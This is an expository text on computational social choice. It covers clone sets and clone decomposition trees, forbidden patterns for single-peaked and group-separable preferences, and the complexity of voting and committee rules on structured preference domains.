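A faster method looks for all the groups of candidates that voters keep together. A clone set is a group of candidates that stand next to one another, in some order, in every voter's ranking. Nicolaus Tideman introduced the idea in 1987 to study how similar candidates affect each other's chances. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, give an example with twelve voters:

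| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a1 > a2 > b > c |
| 2 | a2 > a1 > b > c |
| 4 | b > c > a2 > a1 |
| 3 | c > a2 > a1 > b |

Candidates a1 and a2 form a clone set. Under plurality, b wins with four first places. If a2 withdraws, a1 has five first places and wins, so the two clones had been splitting their support.

A single candidate and the full set of candidates are trivially clone sets. Tideman left them out, but later work usually includes them. In the group-separable example with five candidates, the other clone sets are {a, b}, {a, b, c} and {d, e}, each of which consists of the candidates below one of the tree's branchings.

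Clone sets can also overlap. In the earlier example of four voters ranking six cities, three voters rank Nice > Madrid > Lisbon and the fourth reverses this order. Nice and Madrid form a clone set, and so do Madrid and Lisbon. In *Clone Structures in Voters' Preferences* (2011), Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko prove that if two clone sets overlap and neither contains the other, then their union, their intersection and the part of each set outside the other are all clone sets.

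They also prove that there are only two basic arrangements of clone sets. In a "string of sausages", every voter ranks the candidates in one fixed order or its reverse, so any run of neighbours is a clone set. With four candidates, this gives ten clone sets. In a "fat sausage", the only clone sets are the single candidates and the full set, which makes five for four candidates. All other collections of clone sets come from replacing candidates in one of these arrangements with groups that have their own arrangement.

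### The clone decomposition tree

This nesting makes it possible to draw all the clone sets of a profile as one tree, the clone decomposition tree. Its leaves are the candidates, and each higher node represents a clone set. Unlike the binary trees of group-separability, it allows a node to have more than two branches. There are two types of node, which take their names from Booth and Lueker's PQ-trees:

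- At a Q-node, the branches have a fixed order, and each voter follows either this order or its reverse. Any run of neighbouring branches forms a clone set.
- At a P-node, voters rank the branches in such varied ways that no clone set combines two or more of them without containing them all.

A node with two branches meets both descriptions, and we count it as a Q-node here.

For the four voters and six cities, the root has two branches, North America and Europe. Europe splits into Bergen and the three southern cities, which are the branches of a Q-node in the order Nice, Madrid, Lisbon. For the three voters whose axis we found, the root separates {d, e} from {a, b, c}. The voters rank a, b and c in the orders b > c > a, c > b > a and c > a > b. No two of these candidates are neighbours in all three rankings, so the three are the branches of a P-node.

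According to Elkind and colleagues, Alexander Karpov proved in 2019 that a profile is group-separable exactly when its clone decomposition tree has only Q-nodes. If a Q-node has more than two branches, we can cut its order anywhere, then keep cutting the resulting parts until every branching is binary. A P-node can't be split this way. Dividing its candidates into two groups, with each voter ranking all of one group above all of the other, would require two clone sets that together cover all its branches. But any clone set smaller than the node's full candidate set lies within one branch, and a P-node has at least three.

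The example with a P-node therefore has an axis but no binary tree. The recursive method can separate d and e from the rest, but then fails because it finds no cut for a, b and c.

A computer can build the clone decomposition tree in time proportional to mn, so recognising group-separable profiles takes linear time, as with single-peaked ones. Part of this result comes from genetics, where researchers look for groups of genes that stay close together in several species. If each genome is a ranking of the same genes, a group that stays together in all of them is a clone set, which biologists call a common interval. De Montgolfier, Raffinot and Rusu (2013), in *Easy identification of generalized common and conserved nested intervals*, credit Bergeron and colleagues (2008) with the linear-time construction.

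Clone decomposition trees also help in designing voting rules. Berker and colleagues apply a rule first to the branches of the tree and then within the winning branch. In the example with twelve voters, the pair a1 and a2 wins the first plurality vote with five votes, to four for b and three for c. Nine of the twelve voters prefer a2 to a1, so a2 is elected. The same procedure can stop clones from spoiling each other's chances under any rule that treats all candidates alike.

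### When the binary tree is unique

The clone decomposition tree of a profile is always unique, but the binary tree may not be. A Q-node with three branches can become binary in two ways, one with four branches in five ways, and one with five branches in 14 ways. These are the Catalan numbers that count the trees for a single ranking. The choices at different nodes are independent, so we multiply these numbers to get the total number of binary trees. The binary tree is unique when every node has two branches. The city example has one Q-node with three branches and otherwise only nodes with two, so exactly two binary trees fit.

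Two voters are enough to determine any binary tree. The first can make any choices, and the second reverses them at every other level of the tree. The second voter therefore reverses exactly one of the choices at any branching and the one directly below it, which prevents the two branchings from merging into one Q-node. In the example tree (((a, b), c), (d, e)), voters 1 and 3 are such a pair. They agree about which side of the root is better, disagree at both branchings on the next level, and agree about a and b. Voter 2's ranking also fits the tree but isn't needed to find it.

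### Small patterns that prove failure

When an algorithm reports that no axis or tree exists, a user can confirm this by checking a small part of the profile instead of the whole computation. Ballester and Haeringer showed that every profile that is not single-peaked, and every profile that is not group-separable, contains a violation involving either three voters and three candidates or two voters and four candidates. The table also includes a similar result by Kraiczy and Elkind for group-separable preferences on a caterpillar tree.

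| Structure | Problem with three voters and three candidates | Problem with two voters and four candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Axis | each candidate comes last once | the voters agree on third place but not on last place |
| Binary tree | each candidate comes second once | a > b > c > d and b > d > a > c |
| Caterpillar tree | each candidate comes second once | the candidates in first and last place for one voter are second and third for the other |

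The condition on three candidates is a form of value restriction and does not by itself guarantee an axis or tree. Any set of rankings that meets this condition but has no axis or tree contains one of the patterns with four candidates.

The rankings a > b > c > d and d > b > c > a, which we saw have no common axis, contain the two-voter pattern that rules one out. Both voters rank c third but disagree about which candidate is last.

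For a binary tree, the pattern is the counterexample to Inada's original claim about triples. Two rankings without this pattern differ by a separable permutation. *Longest Common Pattern between two Permutations* characterises these permutations, as Karpov's criterion does, by the absence of P-nodes, which the paper calls "prime" nodes.

One such pattern rules out an axis or tree for the whole profile, no matter how many other voters and candidates there are. An axis or tree that fit the whole profile would still fit after we deleted every voter and candidate outside the pattern, but none fits the pattern. Anyone can therefore verify that no axis or tree exists by checking eight or nine positions in the rankings.

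The linear-time method for finding an axis can also identify these patterns. If it stops because three unplaced candidates each come last for some voter, those candidates and voters form the pattern with three candidates. If it has to put x next to both l and r, one voter ranks r > x > l and another ranks l > x > r. Both also prefer some unplaced candidate y to x, so among l, r, x and y, they both rank x third but rank different candidates last. If the method has to put two candidates in the same place, the profile again contains one of the two patterns.

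Searching for the patterns directly would take much longer. With 100 voters and 20 candidates, there are about 24 million ways to choose two voters and four candidates, while the profile has only 2,000 entries. The patterns are more useful for explaining why a profile fails and for proving theorems than for testing large profiles.

Any hereditary domain has a list of forbidden patterns, but the list may be infinite. Elkind and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Chen and colleagues that the list is infinite for Euclidean preferences on a line, where voters rank candidates by distance. Chen and colleagues construct ever larger profiles that do not fit this model but would fit if any one voter were removed. Checking a fixed number of voters and candidates at a time therefore cannot detect all of these failures.

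### Recognising a caterpillar tree

For a caterpillar tree, the recursive method reduces to finding a candidate whom every voter ranks either first or last, removing that candidate and repeating until two candidates remain. The order of removal gives the tree. If several candidates qualify at once, any of them can be removed first, because removing a candidate from a caterpillar tree leaves another caterpillar tree.

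In the rankings a > d > c > b, b > d > c > a and c > d > b > a, every voter ranks a first or last. Once a is removed, every voter ranks b first or last. This gives the tree (a, (b, (c, d))). The search fails immediately for the rankings that gave the tree (((a, b), c), (d, e)). Voter 1 has a and e at the ends of the ranking and voter 2 has d and c, so no candidate is at an end for both. Restricted to these four candidates, the rankings are a > c > d > e and d > e > a > c, which match the two-voter pattern for caterpillar trees.

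Kraiczy and Elkind use this search to prove that the patterns in the table are the only obstacles. Suppose the search gets stuck, and let a and b be the candidates at the two ends of one voter's ranking. Since a does not qualify, a second voter ranks a in the middle. If the second voter also ranks b in the middle, the two rankings have four different candidates at their ends, which is the pattern with four candidates. Otherwise, the second voter has b at one end and another candidate, c, at the other.

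Since b does not qualify either, a third voter has b in the middle. If this voter has a and c at the ends, then each of a, b and c is ranked second among the three by a different voter, which is the pattern with three candidates. Otherwise, the third voter also has a or c in the middle. If a is in the middle, the third voter has no end candidate in common with the first voter, and if c is, none in common with the second. Either way, the pattern with four candidates appears.

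### What a fit says about the voters

When an axis or tree fits voters' rankings, the fit shows only that the rankings are consistent with reasoning based on that axis or tree. Kraiczy and Elkind describe an axis and a tree as explaining the reasoning behind voters' decisions, which is a natural interpretation, but the voters may not have reasoned that way. For example, if they all copy the same ranking of ten candidates from a party leaflet, 512 axes and 4,862 binary trees fit perfectly, although no voter has thought about the candidates' positions or sorted them into groups.

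Small profiles often fit an axis or a tree by chance. For example, most profiles with three voters and three candidates fit both an axis and a binary tree. A fit is much stronger evidence when many voters with different rankings share one structure, because unrelated rankings are very unlikely to do so.

Even then, the rankings may have more than one explanation. The four rankings that put a and b in the top two places and c and d in the bottom two fit both the axis c, a, b, d and the tree ((a, b), (c, d)). One observer might conclude that the voters prefer moderate candidates, and another that they sort the candidates into two groups. When the algorithm finds an axis, it gives only the order of the candidates. It does not show whether that order reflects economic policy, age or something else, which end is the left, or how far apart the candidates are.

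Clone sets need similar care, because voters may rank two candidates next to each other without considering them similar. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko give the rankings b > c > a > d and c > b > a > d, which fit the axis a, b, c, d. Candidates a and d form a clone set although they are at opposite ends of the axis, and could be two extremists whom both voters dislike. More generally, a clone set forms at most two separate blocks on an axis, and if there are two, every voter's favourite lies between them.

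A looser structure is easier to fit, so a fit tells us less about the preferences. Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová (2020), in *Recognizing Single-Peaked Preferences on an Arbitrary Graph*, replace the axis with a network of candidates and require each voter's top sets to be connected in it. Every profile fits a network that links every pair of candidates, so they look for one with as few links as possible. They prove that finding such a network is NP-hard in general.

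Failing to find an axis or tree does not prove that the voters weren't using one, either. One careless ballot among thousands can rule out every axis and every tree, and some voters may be using a different axis from the rest.

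## Voting problems that become easy on an axis

In 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given candidate wins under the Dodgson rule or to find a Kemeny ranking. They argued that a good voting rule must produce a result quickly, because otherwise "a candidate's mandate might have expired before it was ever recognized" (quoted by Elkind and colleagues).

Research that Toby Walsh started in 2007 shows that such hardness often disappears when preferences are single-peaked, for one of two reasons. Some rules become easy because a single-peaked profile always has a weak Condorcet winner, and for these rules the axis need not be known. Other rules become easy because an algorithm can work along the axis, which the recognition methods of the previous section can find.

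### Why three rules are hard in general

The Kemeny rule chooses a ranking with the smallest total swap distance to the voters' rankings. For each pair of candidates, this total counts the voters who disagree with the chosen ranking's order. If the majorities form a cycle, every ranking must overturn at least one of them. Suppose three voters rank a > b > c, two rank b > c > a and two rank c > a > b. Then a beats b by 5–2, b beats c by 5–2 and c beats a by 4–3. The ranking a > b > c overturns only the narrowest majority and has a total distance of 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. The rankings b > c > a and c > a > b each overturn a 5–2 majority and have a total of 10. With many candidates the cycles overlap, and it is hard to find the set of majorities that breaks every cycle when overturned and adds the least to the total distance.

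The Dodgson rule counts the adjacent swaps that each candidate needs to become a Condorcet winner. Moving a candidate up a ballot takes it past several rivals, and the combination differs from ballot to ballot. The Young rule instead counts how many voters must be deleted. Deleting a voter helps the candidate against the rivals that the voter ranks above it, but hurts it against the others. The Young rule requires only a weak Condorcet winner, while a variant called strongYoung requires a strict one.

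Finding the winner under any of these rules also requires comparing each candidate's best score with everyone else's. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe proved in 1997 that the Dodgson winner problem is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve if it could send one batch of questions to an NP solver. Similar results followed for the other two rules.

### Rules that elect weak Condorcet winners

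The following five rankings are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, d, e.

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a > b > c > d > e |
| 2 | b > a > c > d > e |
| 3 | c > b > d > a > e |
| 4 | d > e > c > b > a |
| 5 | d > c > e > b > a |

The median favourite is c, so c is the Condorcet winner. It needs no swaps or deletions to become one, so it wins under the Dodgson and Young rules without any search. It also wins under the Kemeny rule. Walsh observed that, when the number of voters is odd, the same reasoning applies to every rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

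For an even number of voters, *Bypassing Combinatorial Protections* (Brandt, Brill and colleagues, 2015) considers rules that return exactly the weak Condorcet winners whenever any exist. Such a rule is easy to compute on single-peaked profiles, because we can find the weak Condorcet winners by comparing all pairs of candidates or, if we know the axis, by finding the two median voters.

The Young rule is of this kind, because a weak Condorcet winner needs no deletions and every other candidate needs at least one. StrongYoung is not, but its winners are still easy to compute. If the two median voters have different favourites, deleting one voter from either half of the line leaves a single median voter, so exactly these two favourites win. For example, if one voter ranks a > b > c and another ranks c > b > a, all three candidates are weak Condorcet winners, but strongYoung elects only a and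 c.

### The Kemeny ranking is the majority ranking

When the number of voters n is odd, single-peakedness also gives us the full Kemeny ranking. Whichever way a ranking orders two candidates, at least the minority on that pair will disagree with it. Because the majority relation is transitive, one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and this ranking has the smallest possible total distance. Any other ranking reverses at least one majority and has a larger total.

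In the example, the majority ranking is c > b > d > a > e. Its total distance from the five voters' rankings is 16, the sum of the minority sizes over the ten pairs. Moving b above c would raise this to 17, because three voters prefer c to b and only two prefer b to c.

With an even number of voters, there may be several Kemeny rankings. Strict majorities still form no cycle, so a ranking is optimal exactly when it respects all of them. It can order tied pairs in any way that keeps the ranking transitive. We saw earlier that no collective ranking matches the pairwise results when two voters rank b > a > c and two rank c > b > a. The Kemeny rule gives three rankings for this profile: b > a > c, b > c > a and c > b > a. All three put b above a, while c can take any position because it ties with both.

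The candidates who come first in some Kemeny ranking are b and c, the two weak Condorcet winners. In every single-peaked profile, the Kemeny winners are the weak Condorcet winners, because a candidate can come first in a ranking that respects all strict majorities exactly when no other candidate beats it.

Elkind and colleagues say, without restricting the profile, that the Kemeny rule returns exactly the weak Condorcet winners, but Brandt and colleagues point out that this is false in general. Suppose three voters rank d first and three rank d last, and the voters in each group rank the other candidates a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. Candidate d ties with every other candidate and is the only weak Condorcet winner. Yet a > b > c > d and d > a > b > c are both optimal Kemeny rankings, so a also wins under the Kemeny rule.

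### Rules that eliminate candidates one by one

The shortcut also covers the Coombs rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places. This rule can miss the Condorcet winner in general, but Elkind and colleagues report that it always elects the Condorcet winner when the profile is single-peaked and n is odd. In the example, it eliminates e, then a, then d, each with three last places, and c beats b in the final round.

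Instant-runoff voting, also known as the single transferable vote, eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places instead. It removes e, who has none, and then has to break a tie between a, b and c, who have one each. If it eliminates a or c next, b eventually wins, and if it eliminates b, d wins, so the Condorcet winner c loses however the tie is broken.

Finding the winner is fast when ties are broken in one fixed way. Deciding whether a given candidate wins under at least one way of breaking ties is NP-hard in general, and in 2022 Elkind and colleagues listed the single-peaked case as open.

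### The Dodgson rule with an even number of voters

The Dodgson rule can exclude some weak Condorcet winners, so for even n the shortcut is not enough to determine the winners. With two voters who rank b > a > c and two who rank c > b > a, both b and c are weak Condorcet winners. Candidate b ties only with c, and one swap in a c > b > a ballot breaks the tie in b's favor. Candidate c ties with both a and b and needs two swaps, so the Dodgson rule elects b alone.

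Swaps can destroy the single-peaked structure that makes the problem easy. On the axis a, b, c, d, moving c up one place in a > b > c > d gives a > c > b > d, which has a valley at b. An algorithm therefore cannot rely on the altered profile being single-peaked.

Brandt and colleagues proved that every Dodgson winner of a single-peaked profile is a weak Condorcet winner, and that such a candidate p can be made a strict winner with the fewest possible swaps of adjacent candidates by changing at most two ballots. Suppose p ties with some candidates to its left. Half of the voters prefer the furthest of them to p. Because their rankings are single-peaked, these voters also prefer everyone in between to p, so all the ties on this side involve the same half of the voters. To break the ties, p has to overtake the furthest candidate in at least one of their ballots, and passing the rest in that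 same ballot takes no more swaps than passing them elsewhere. Changing one ballot is therefore enough for the left side, and changing another is enough for the right.

The algorithm tries every suitable pair of ballots for each weak Condorcet winner and keeps the cheapest. With 100 voters, it tries fewer than 10,000 ordered pairs per candidate.

This method finds the winners but not the other candidates' scores, which are needed to rank everyone by the Dodgson rule. *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner* (2018), by Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the score of any candidate p in a single-peaked profile. The algorithm works because each voter prefers p either to everyone on p's left or to everyone on p's right, so raising p in one ballot helps p against candidates on only one side.

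### Choosing a representative committee

Electing a committee that represents a range of opinion takes more than finding a Condorcet winner. In 1983, Chamberlin and Courant proposed a rule for this problem. Each voter's representative is the committee member they rank highest, and the voter gives the committee that member's Borda score. With five candidates, this score ranges from 4 for a first choice to 0 for a last choice. The rule elects the committee of k members with the highest total. Chamberlin and Courant also suggested that each member should cast one vote in the assembly for each voter they represent.

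Under unrestricted preferences, finding the best committee is NP-hard. A candidate who improves one committee may add nothing to another that already contains someone similar, so we cannot judge candidates one at a time. In the example, c has the highest Borda score, 13, followed by b and d with 12 each. But c paired with either b or d scores only 16, while b and d together score 18.

Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann (2014), in *On the Computation of Fully Proportional Representation*, solved the problem for single-peaked profiles by building committees from left to right. Let z(t, j) be the highest score of any committee of j members whose rightmost member is t. For a single member, z(t, 1) is just t's Borda score. For larger committees, the algorithm tries every possible second-rightmost member p:

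z(t, j) = max over p to the left of t of [ z(p, j − 1) + gain(p, t) ]

Here gain(p, t) is the number of points that voters would gain by switching from p to t, counting only those who prefer t. If s_i(x) is the score that voter i gives to x, then

gain(p, t) = sum over all voters i of max(0, s_i(t) − s_i(p)).

This formula compares t only with p, although the committee may have other members further left. This is enough because single-peaked rankings have no valleys. Suppose a voter's representative is some q to the left of p, so the voter prefers q to p. If the voter also preferred t to p, the ranking would have a valley at p, between q and t. So the voter prefers p to t, keeps q as representative and adds nothing to the gain. Only voters represented by p can switch to t, and the formula counts exactly what they gain.

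The formula would go wrong if a ranking had a valley. For example, the politician who ranks the tax rates 20 > 70 > 40 > 55 > 10 is already represented by 20, the favourite, on a committee of 20 and 40. Adding 70 therefore gives a true gain of zero, but the formula adds one point because the politician prefers 70 to 40.

For a committee of two in the example, the algorithm starts from the single-candidate scores and adds a second member further right.

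| Left member | Score alone | With b | With c | With d | With e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 13 | 16 | 17 | 13 |
| b | 12 | – | 16 | 18 | 15 |
| c | 13 | – | – | 16 | 14 |
| d | 12 | – | – | – | 12 |

Candidate b alone scores 3 + 4 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 12. When d joins, voters 4 and 5 switch to d and gain three points each, while the other three stay with b. The total of 18 is the highest in the table, so b and d win. In Chamberlin and Courant's assembly, b would have three votes and d two. The Condorcet winner c has no seat, so searching only for Condorcet winners would not have found this committee.

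To add a third member, the algorithm needs only the best score in each column, which is 13 for pairs ending in b, 16 for c, 18 for d and 15 for e. Adding d to the best pair ending in b gives 13 + 6 = 19, and adding it to a best pair ending in c gives 16 + 3 = 19. No other extension scores higher, so the committees {a, b, d}, {a, c, d} and {b, c, d} tie for the best score.

With 100 candidates, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 possible committees of ten but only 4,950 pairs of candidates. For 1,000 voters, computing every gain takes about five million score comparisons, and filling in the table takes far fewer steps. The running time is proportional to nm² for n voters and m candidates. The method also works with other scores, as long as no voter gives a candidate more points than one they rank higher.

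### Changing what the committee should achieve

A variant of the rule that scores a committee by its least satisfied voter is even easier on an axis. Suppose we want every voter to have a first or second choice on the committee. Each voter's top two candidates are next to each other on the axis, so the task is to choose a committee that includes at least one candidate from each of these pairs.

Betzler and colleagues' algorithm goes through the candidates from left to right along the axis and adds one only when it is the last who can satisfy some voter not yet satisfied. In the example, voters 1 and 2 are satisfied by a or b, voter 3 by b or c, voter 4 by d or e, and voter 5 by c or d. The algorithm first adds b, the last candidate who can satisfy voters 1 and 2, and b also satisfies voter 3. It then adds d, the last who can satisfy voter 5, and d also satisfies voter 4. The resulting committee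 is again b and d. A committee that gave everyone their first choice would need four members.

Another variant, which Burt Monroe proposed in 1995, is much harder. It requires all members to represent the same number of voters, up to rounding, so that each member can have one vote in the assembly. Elkind and colleagues give an example with ten voters and six seats. Five voters rank a first, and the other five each rank a different one of b, c, d, e and f first. Chamberlin and Courant's rule elects all six candidates, with a representing half the electorate. Under Monroe's rule, a member can represent at most two voters, so at least three of a's supporters must have a different representative.

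This requirement breaks the recurrence because adding a member on the right may force voters elsewhere on the axis to change representatives, so the effect no longer depends only on the neighbour p. Betzler and colleagues proved that Monroe's rule remains NP-hard on single-peaked profiles for some ways of scoring representatives. They found polynomial-time algorithms for the version where a committee's score is that of its least satisfied voter, and for approval scores, where a representative is either acceptable or not. Elkind and colleagues still listed the question as open for Borda scores in 2022.

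### Losing a protection against manipulation

Fast algorithms are not always welcome. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that almost every voting rule is open to strategic voting, but a successful strategy may be hard to find. From 1989 onwards, Bartholdi, Tovey, Trick and James Orlin suggested choosing voting rules for which this task is NP-hard. Later researchers proved many such results, covering three kinds of attack:

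- In manipulation, a coalition of voters coordinates false ballots.
- In control, an organiser adds or removes voters or candidates.
- In bribery, an outsider with a limited budget pays voters to change their ballots.

In *The Shield that Never Was*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2009) argued that much of this protection never existed for electorates with single-peaked preferences. In their model, the axis is public, and false ballots must also be single-peaked on it.

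For plurality, they study an organiser who adds or deletes candidates to make someone win or lose. All six versions of the problem they consider are NP-hard in general but solvable in polynomial time on an axis. When a candidate leaves, each of its supporters moves to the nearest remaining candidate on one side or the other, so the effects stay local and an algorithm can work along the axis. In the example with five voters, d leads with two first places. An organiser who prefers b can remove a and c, whose supporters both move to b, giving b a 3–2 win.

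In approval voting, voters approve any number of candidates, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. The NP-hard problems are to make a candidate p win by adding or deleting a limited number of voters. On an axis, each voter approves a set of consecutive candidates. Suppose the axis is l, p, q, r, with 5, 4, 2 and 5 approvals respectively. The organiser may add two voters from a pool in which two approve l and p, two approve p and q, and one approves p, q and r.

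The first kind of voter helps l as well as p, and the second helps q as well as p, so neither is better in every respect. In general, such choices can combine in too many ways to check. Here the organiser can start with r, the nearest rival to the right that is level with p or ahead of it. Only voters whose approvals stop before r help p overtake r. The safest of these are the ones whose approvals extend least far to the left. Helping q does no harm, since q is behind p and cannot gain more from these voters than p does. The organiser therefore adds the two who approve p and q, and p wins with 6 approvals to 5 for l and r. Adding the two who approve l and p would have made l win with 7. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that repeating this step for rivals further out, and then for those on the other side, always finds a successful plan if there is one.

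Manipulation can also become easy. Under the veto rule, the candidate with the fewest last places wins. Suppose a coalition whose members' votes have different weights wants c to beat a and b. It may need to divide its vetoes almost evenly between a and b, and deciding whether a set of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is NP-complete. On an axis, a voter can rank only an end candidate last, so candidates in the middle receive no vetoes, and an end candidate can at best tie with them by also receiving none. The coalition therefore never needs to divide its vetoes evenly.

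Bribery often becomes easy for the same reason that finding the winner does. In the five-voter example, a briber who wants d to win under the Kemeny rule needs d to be the median favourite, so persuading one of voters 1, 2 and 3 to put d first is enough. Brandt and colleagues give polynomial-time bribery algorithms for the Kemeny rule and several others. But if voters have both different weights and different prices, the briber has to find the cheapest group of voters with enough total weight, and the problem remains NP-complete.

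Other protections against manipulation also survive on an axis. Walsh showed in 2007 that manipulating the single transferable vote is NP-hard for a weighted coalition, even with three candidates and single-peaked preferences. Weighted manipulation under Borda also remains NP-hard on an axis, although it is easy with only three candidates. Adding candidates can sometimes make manipulation easier. Faliszewski and colleagues found that when each voter votes against three candidates and for all the others, weighted manipulation on an axis is easy with up to four candidates, NP-hard with five and easy again with six or more.

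A referee asked why a single-peaked electorate would not use a median rule, which gives voters no reason to lie. Faliszewski and colleagues replied that an electorate usually cannot change its voting rule when someone suspects that preferences are single-peaked, and that a strategy-proof rule does not stop an organiser from adding or removing voters. Menon and Larson, in *Reinstating Combinatorial Protections for Manipulation and Bribery* (2015), considered a different remedy, letting voters submit partial rankings.

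For a single-peaked electorate, even the worst case can be easy to solve. This removes the guarantee that the worst case is hard, but the loss is limited because that guarantee was never a strong defence.

### When the axis branches

Some of these results still hold when the axis is replaced by a tree with a candidate at every node, and each voter's preference declines along every path away from their favourite. The tree could be a road network, for example, with possible hospital sites as the candidates. Gabrielle Demange showed in 1982 that a weak Condorcet winner still always exists. The Young and Kemeny winners therefore remain easy to find.

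Finding a full Kemeny ranking is NP-hard again when preferences are single-peaked on a star, a tree in which one central candidate is directly linked to all the others. Every path away from the centre has only one step, so a voter whose favourite is the centre can rank the others in any order. Adding a new candidate whom every voter ranks first therefore makes any profile single-peaked on a star. The new candidate heads the Kemeny ranking, and the rest of it is a Kemeny ranking of the original profile. A fast algorithm for stars would thus solve the problem for unrestricted preferences.

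Peters and colleagues proved that Chamberlin and Courant's rule is also NP-hard on trees with Borda scores, although the version that scores a committee by its least satisfied voter remains easy. A new rightmost member on a line competes with only one neighbour, but committee members on several branches of a tree may compete for the same voters, so an algorithm has to track more combinations.

The number of combinations remains manageable if the tree has few end points. Peters and colleagues extend the method for an axis to such trees, and the extended method runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of end points. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm for Borda scores when only a fixed number of candidates are not end points. A star has only one such candidate, the centre, whom every voter ranks first or second. Once the centre has a seat, the remaining seats should go to the candidates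 with the most first places.

The same rankings may fit several trees, and a poor choice of tree can make the problem look harder than it is. For example, the standard recognition algorithm may return a complicated tree even when the rankings fit a line. Peters and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for finding a suitable tree with the fewest end points.

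## When a binary tree makes voting problems easy

Group-separable preferences rule out majority cycles just as single-peaked ones do, but some voting problems that are easy on an axis remain hard on a binary tree. In *The Complexity of Election Problems with Group-Separable Preferences* (2020), Faliszewski, Karpov and Obraztsova studied problems that are NP-hard in general but easy on an axis. They found that the Young winner is easy to find in every group-separable profile, but that computing a given candidate's Young score, choosing a Chamberlin–Courant committee and several kinds of election control remain NP-hard. These hard problems have faster algorithms when the tree is short.

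### An easy winner and a hard score

A group-separable profile, like a single-peaked one, has a weak Condorcet winner and transitive strict majorities. For both kinds of profile, comparing all pairs of candidates is therefore enough to find the Young winners, the Kemeny winners and rankings, and, when the number of voters is odd, the Dodgson winner.

A candidate's Young score is the number of voters we must delete to make that candidate a weak Condorcet winner. The score matters to anyone who wants to rank all the candidates or know how close a losing candidate came to winning. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that computing it is NP-hard by a reduction from the exact cover problem, which asks whether some of the sets in a collection of three-member sets together contain every object exactly once.

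The smallest election their construction allows has a candidate p and nine rivals, whom we can arrange in a grid:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2 | x3 |
| x4 | x5 | x6 |
| x7 | x8 | x9 |

Candidate p's nine rivals, x1 to x9, are arranged in a three-by-three grid. They form nine triples, which are the three rows, the three columns, and the diagonals {x1, x5, x9}, {x2, x6, x7} and {x3, x4, x8}. Each rival belongs to three triples. For each triple, one voter ranks the six rivals outside it first, in numerical order, then p, and then the triple in reverse order. Two more voters rank p first, followed by all the rivals in reverse order. All eleven rankings fit the caterpillar tree that splits off x1, then x2, and so on up to x9, leaving p last.

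The winner is obvious. Six voters rank x1 first, so x1 is the Condorcet winner. Candidate p loses to every rival by 6–5.

To find p's Young score, suppose we delete the voters for three triples. If c of these triples contain a given rival, p keeps 5 − c votes against that rival, who keeps 3 + c. To avoid defeat, p needs c to be at most 1 against every rival. The three triples have nine places in total and there are nine rivals, so each rival must appear exactly once. Deleting the voters for the three rows therefore works, but if we delete the voters for two rows and a column, p loses 5–3 to a rival who is in both the column and a deleted row.

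Deleting one or two voters is never enough, so p's score is 3. The exact cover is easy to see in this grid, but finding one is NP-hard when there are many rivals and the triples are arbitrary. An algorithm that quickly computed every Young score would also solve that problem.

*Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner* reports that when voters only approve or disapprove of each candidate, too, the Young winner is easy to find but the Young score is NP-hard to compute. In contrast, when preferences are single-peaked on an axis, both the winners and the scores of the Young, Kemeny and Dodgson rules can be computed in polynomial time.

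### Why caterpillar trees allow hard problems

On a caterpillar tree, each candidate in turn takes the highest or lowest place still free in a voter's ranking. A voter can therefore put any set of candidates on top by giving each member the highest free place and every other candidate the lowest. The chosen candidates then appear in the tree's order, and the others appear below them in reverse. Kraiczy and Elkind prove that every ranking on a caterpillar tree has this form.

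An axis and a balanced tree leave far less choice about which candidates can be on top together. For 16 candidates, all three structures allow 2^15 = 32,768 rankings, but they differ in how many sets can fill the top places:

| Structure | Sets that can fill the top 2 places | Top 4 | Top 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Balanced tree | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Caterpillar tree | 120 | 1,820 | 12,870 |

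When preferences are single-peaked, each voter's top candidates must form an unbroken stretch of the axis. On a balanced tree with 16 candidates, a voter's top two must be one of the eight pairs at the bottom of the tree, and the top eight must be one side of the root. On a caterpillar tree, a voter can rank any set of candidates on top. Many existing hardness proofs rely on voters who put particular sets on top, so these proofs also work on caterpillar trees with little or no change.

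### From a network to a committee

The vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard, is to decide whether some k nodes in a network include at least one end of every link. Elkind and colleagues turn it into a committee election under Chamberlin and Courant's rule with top-two approval, where a committee gets one point for each voter whose first or second choice it contains.

The candidates are the points of the network, and each link becomes a voter who ranks its two ends first. Take a network with points a, b, c and d and four links. The following rankings all fit the caterpillar tree (a, (b, (c, d))):

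| Link | Voter's ranking |
|---|---|
| a–b | a > b > d > c |
| a–c | a > c > d > b |
| b–c | b > c > d > a |
| c–d | c > d > b > a |

A committee gets a point from a voter exactly when it includes an end of that voter's link. Candidate c alone gets three points, one from every voter except the one whose link is a–b. Among committees of two, {a, c} and {b, c} get all four points, and the other four committees get three. The sets {a, c} and {b, c} are the only pairs of vertices that cover all four links.

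The same construction works for any network. If the network has n links, a committee of k members can score n exactly when k nodes can cover all the links. A polynomial-time algorithm for choosing the committee would therefore solve vertex cover in polynomial time. Since a score of n means that every voter is satisfied, the construction also proves that maximising the satisfaction of the least satisfied voter is NP-hard. When preferences are single-peaked on an axis, a single pass from left to right solves that problem.

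The construction fails on an axis because each voter's top two candidates must be neighbours. On the axis a, b, c, d, the only possible links are a–b, b–c and c–d, which form a line that is easy to cover. On the balanced tree ((a, b), (c, d)), the only possible links are a–b and c–d. They share no candidate, so choosing one end of each covers both.

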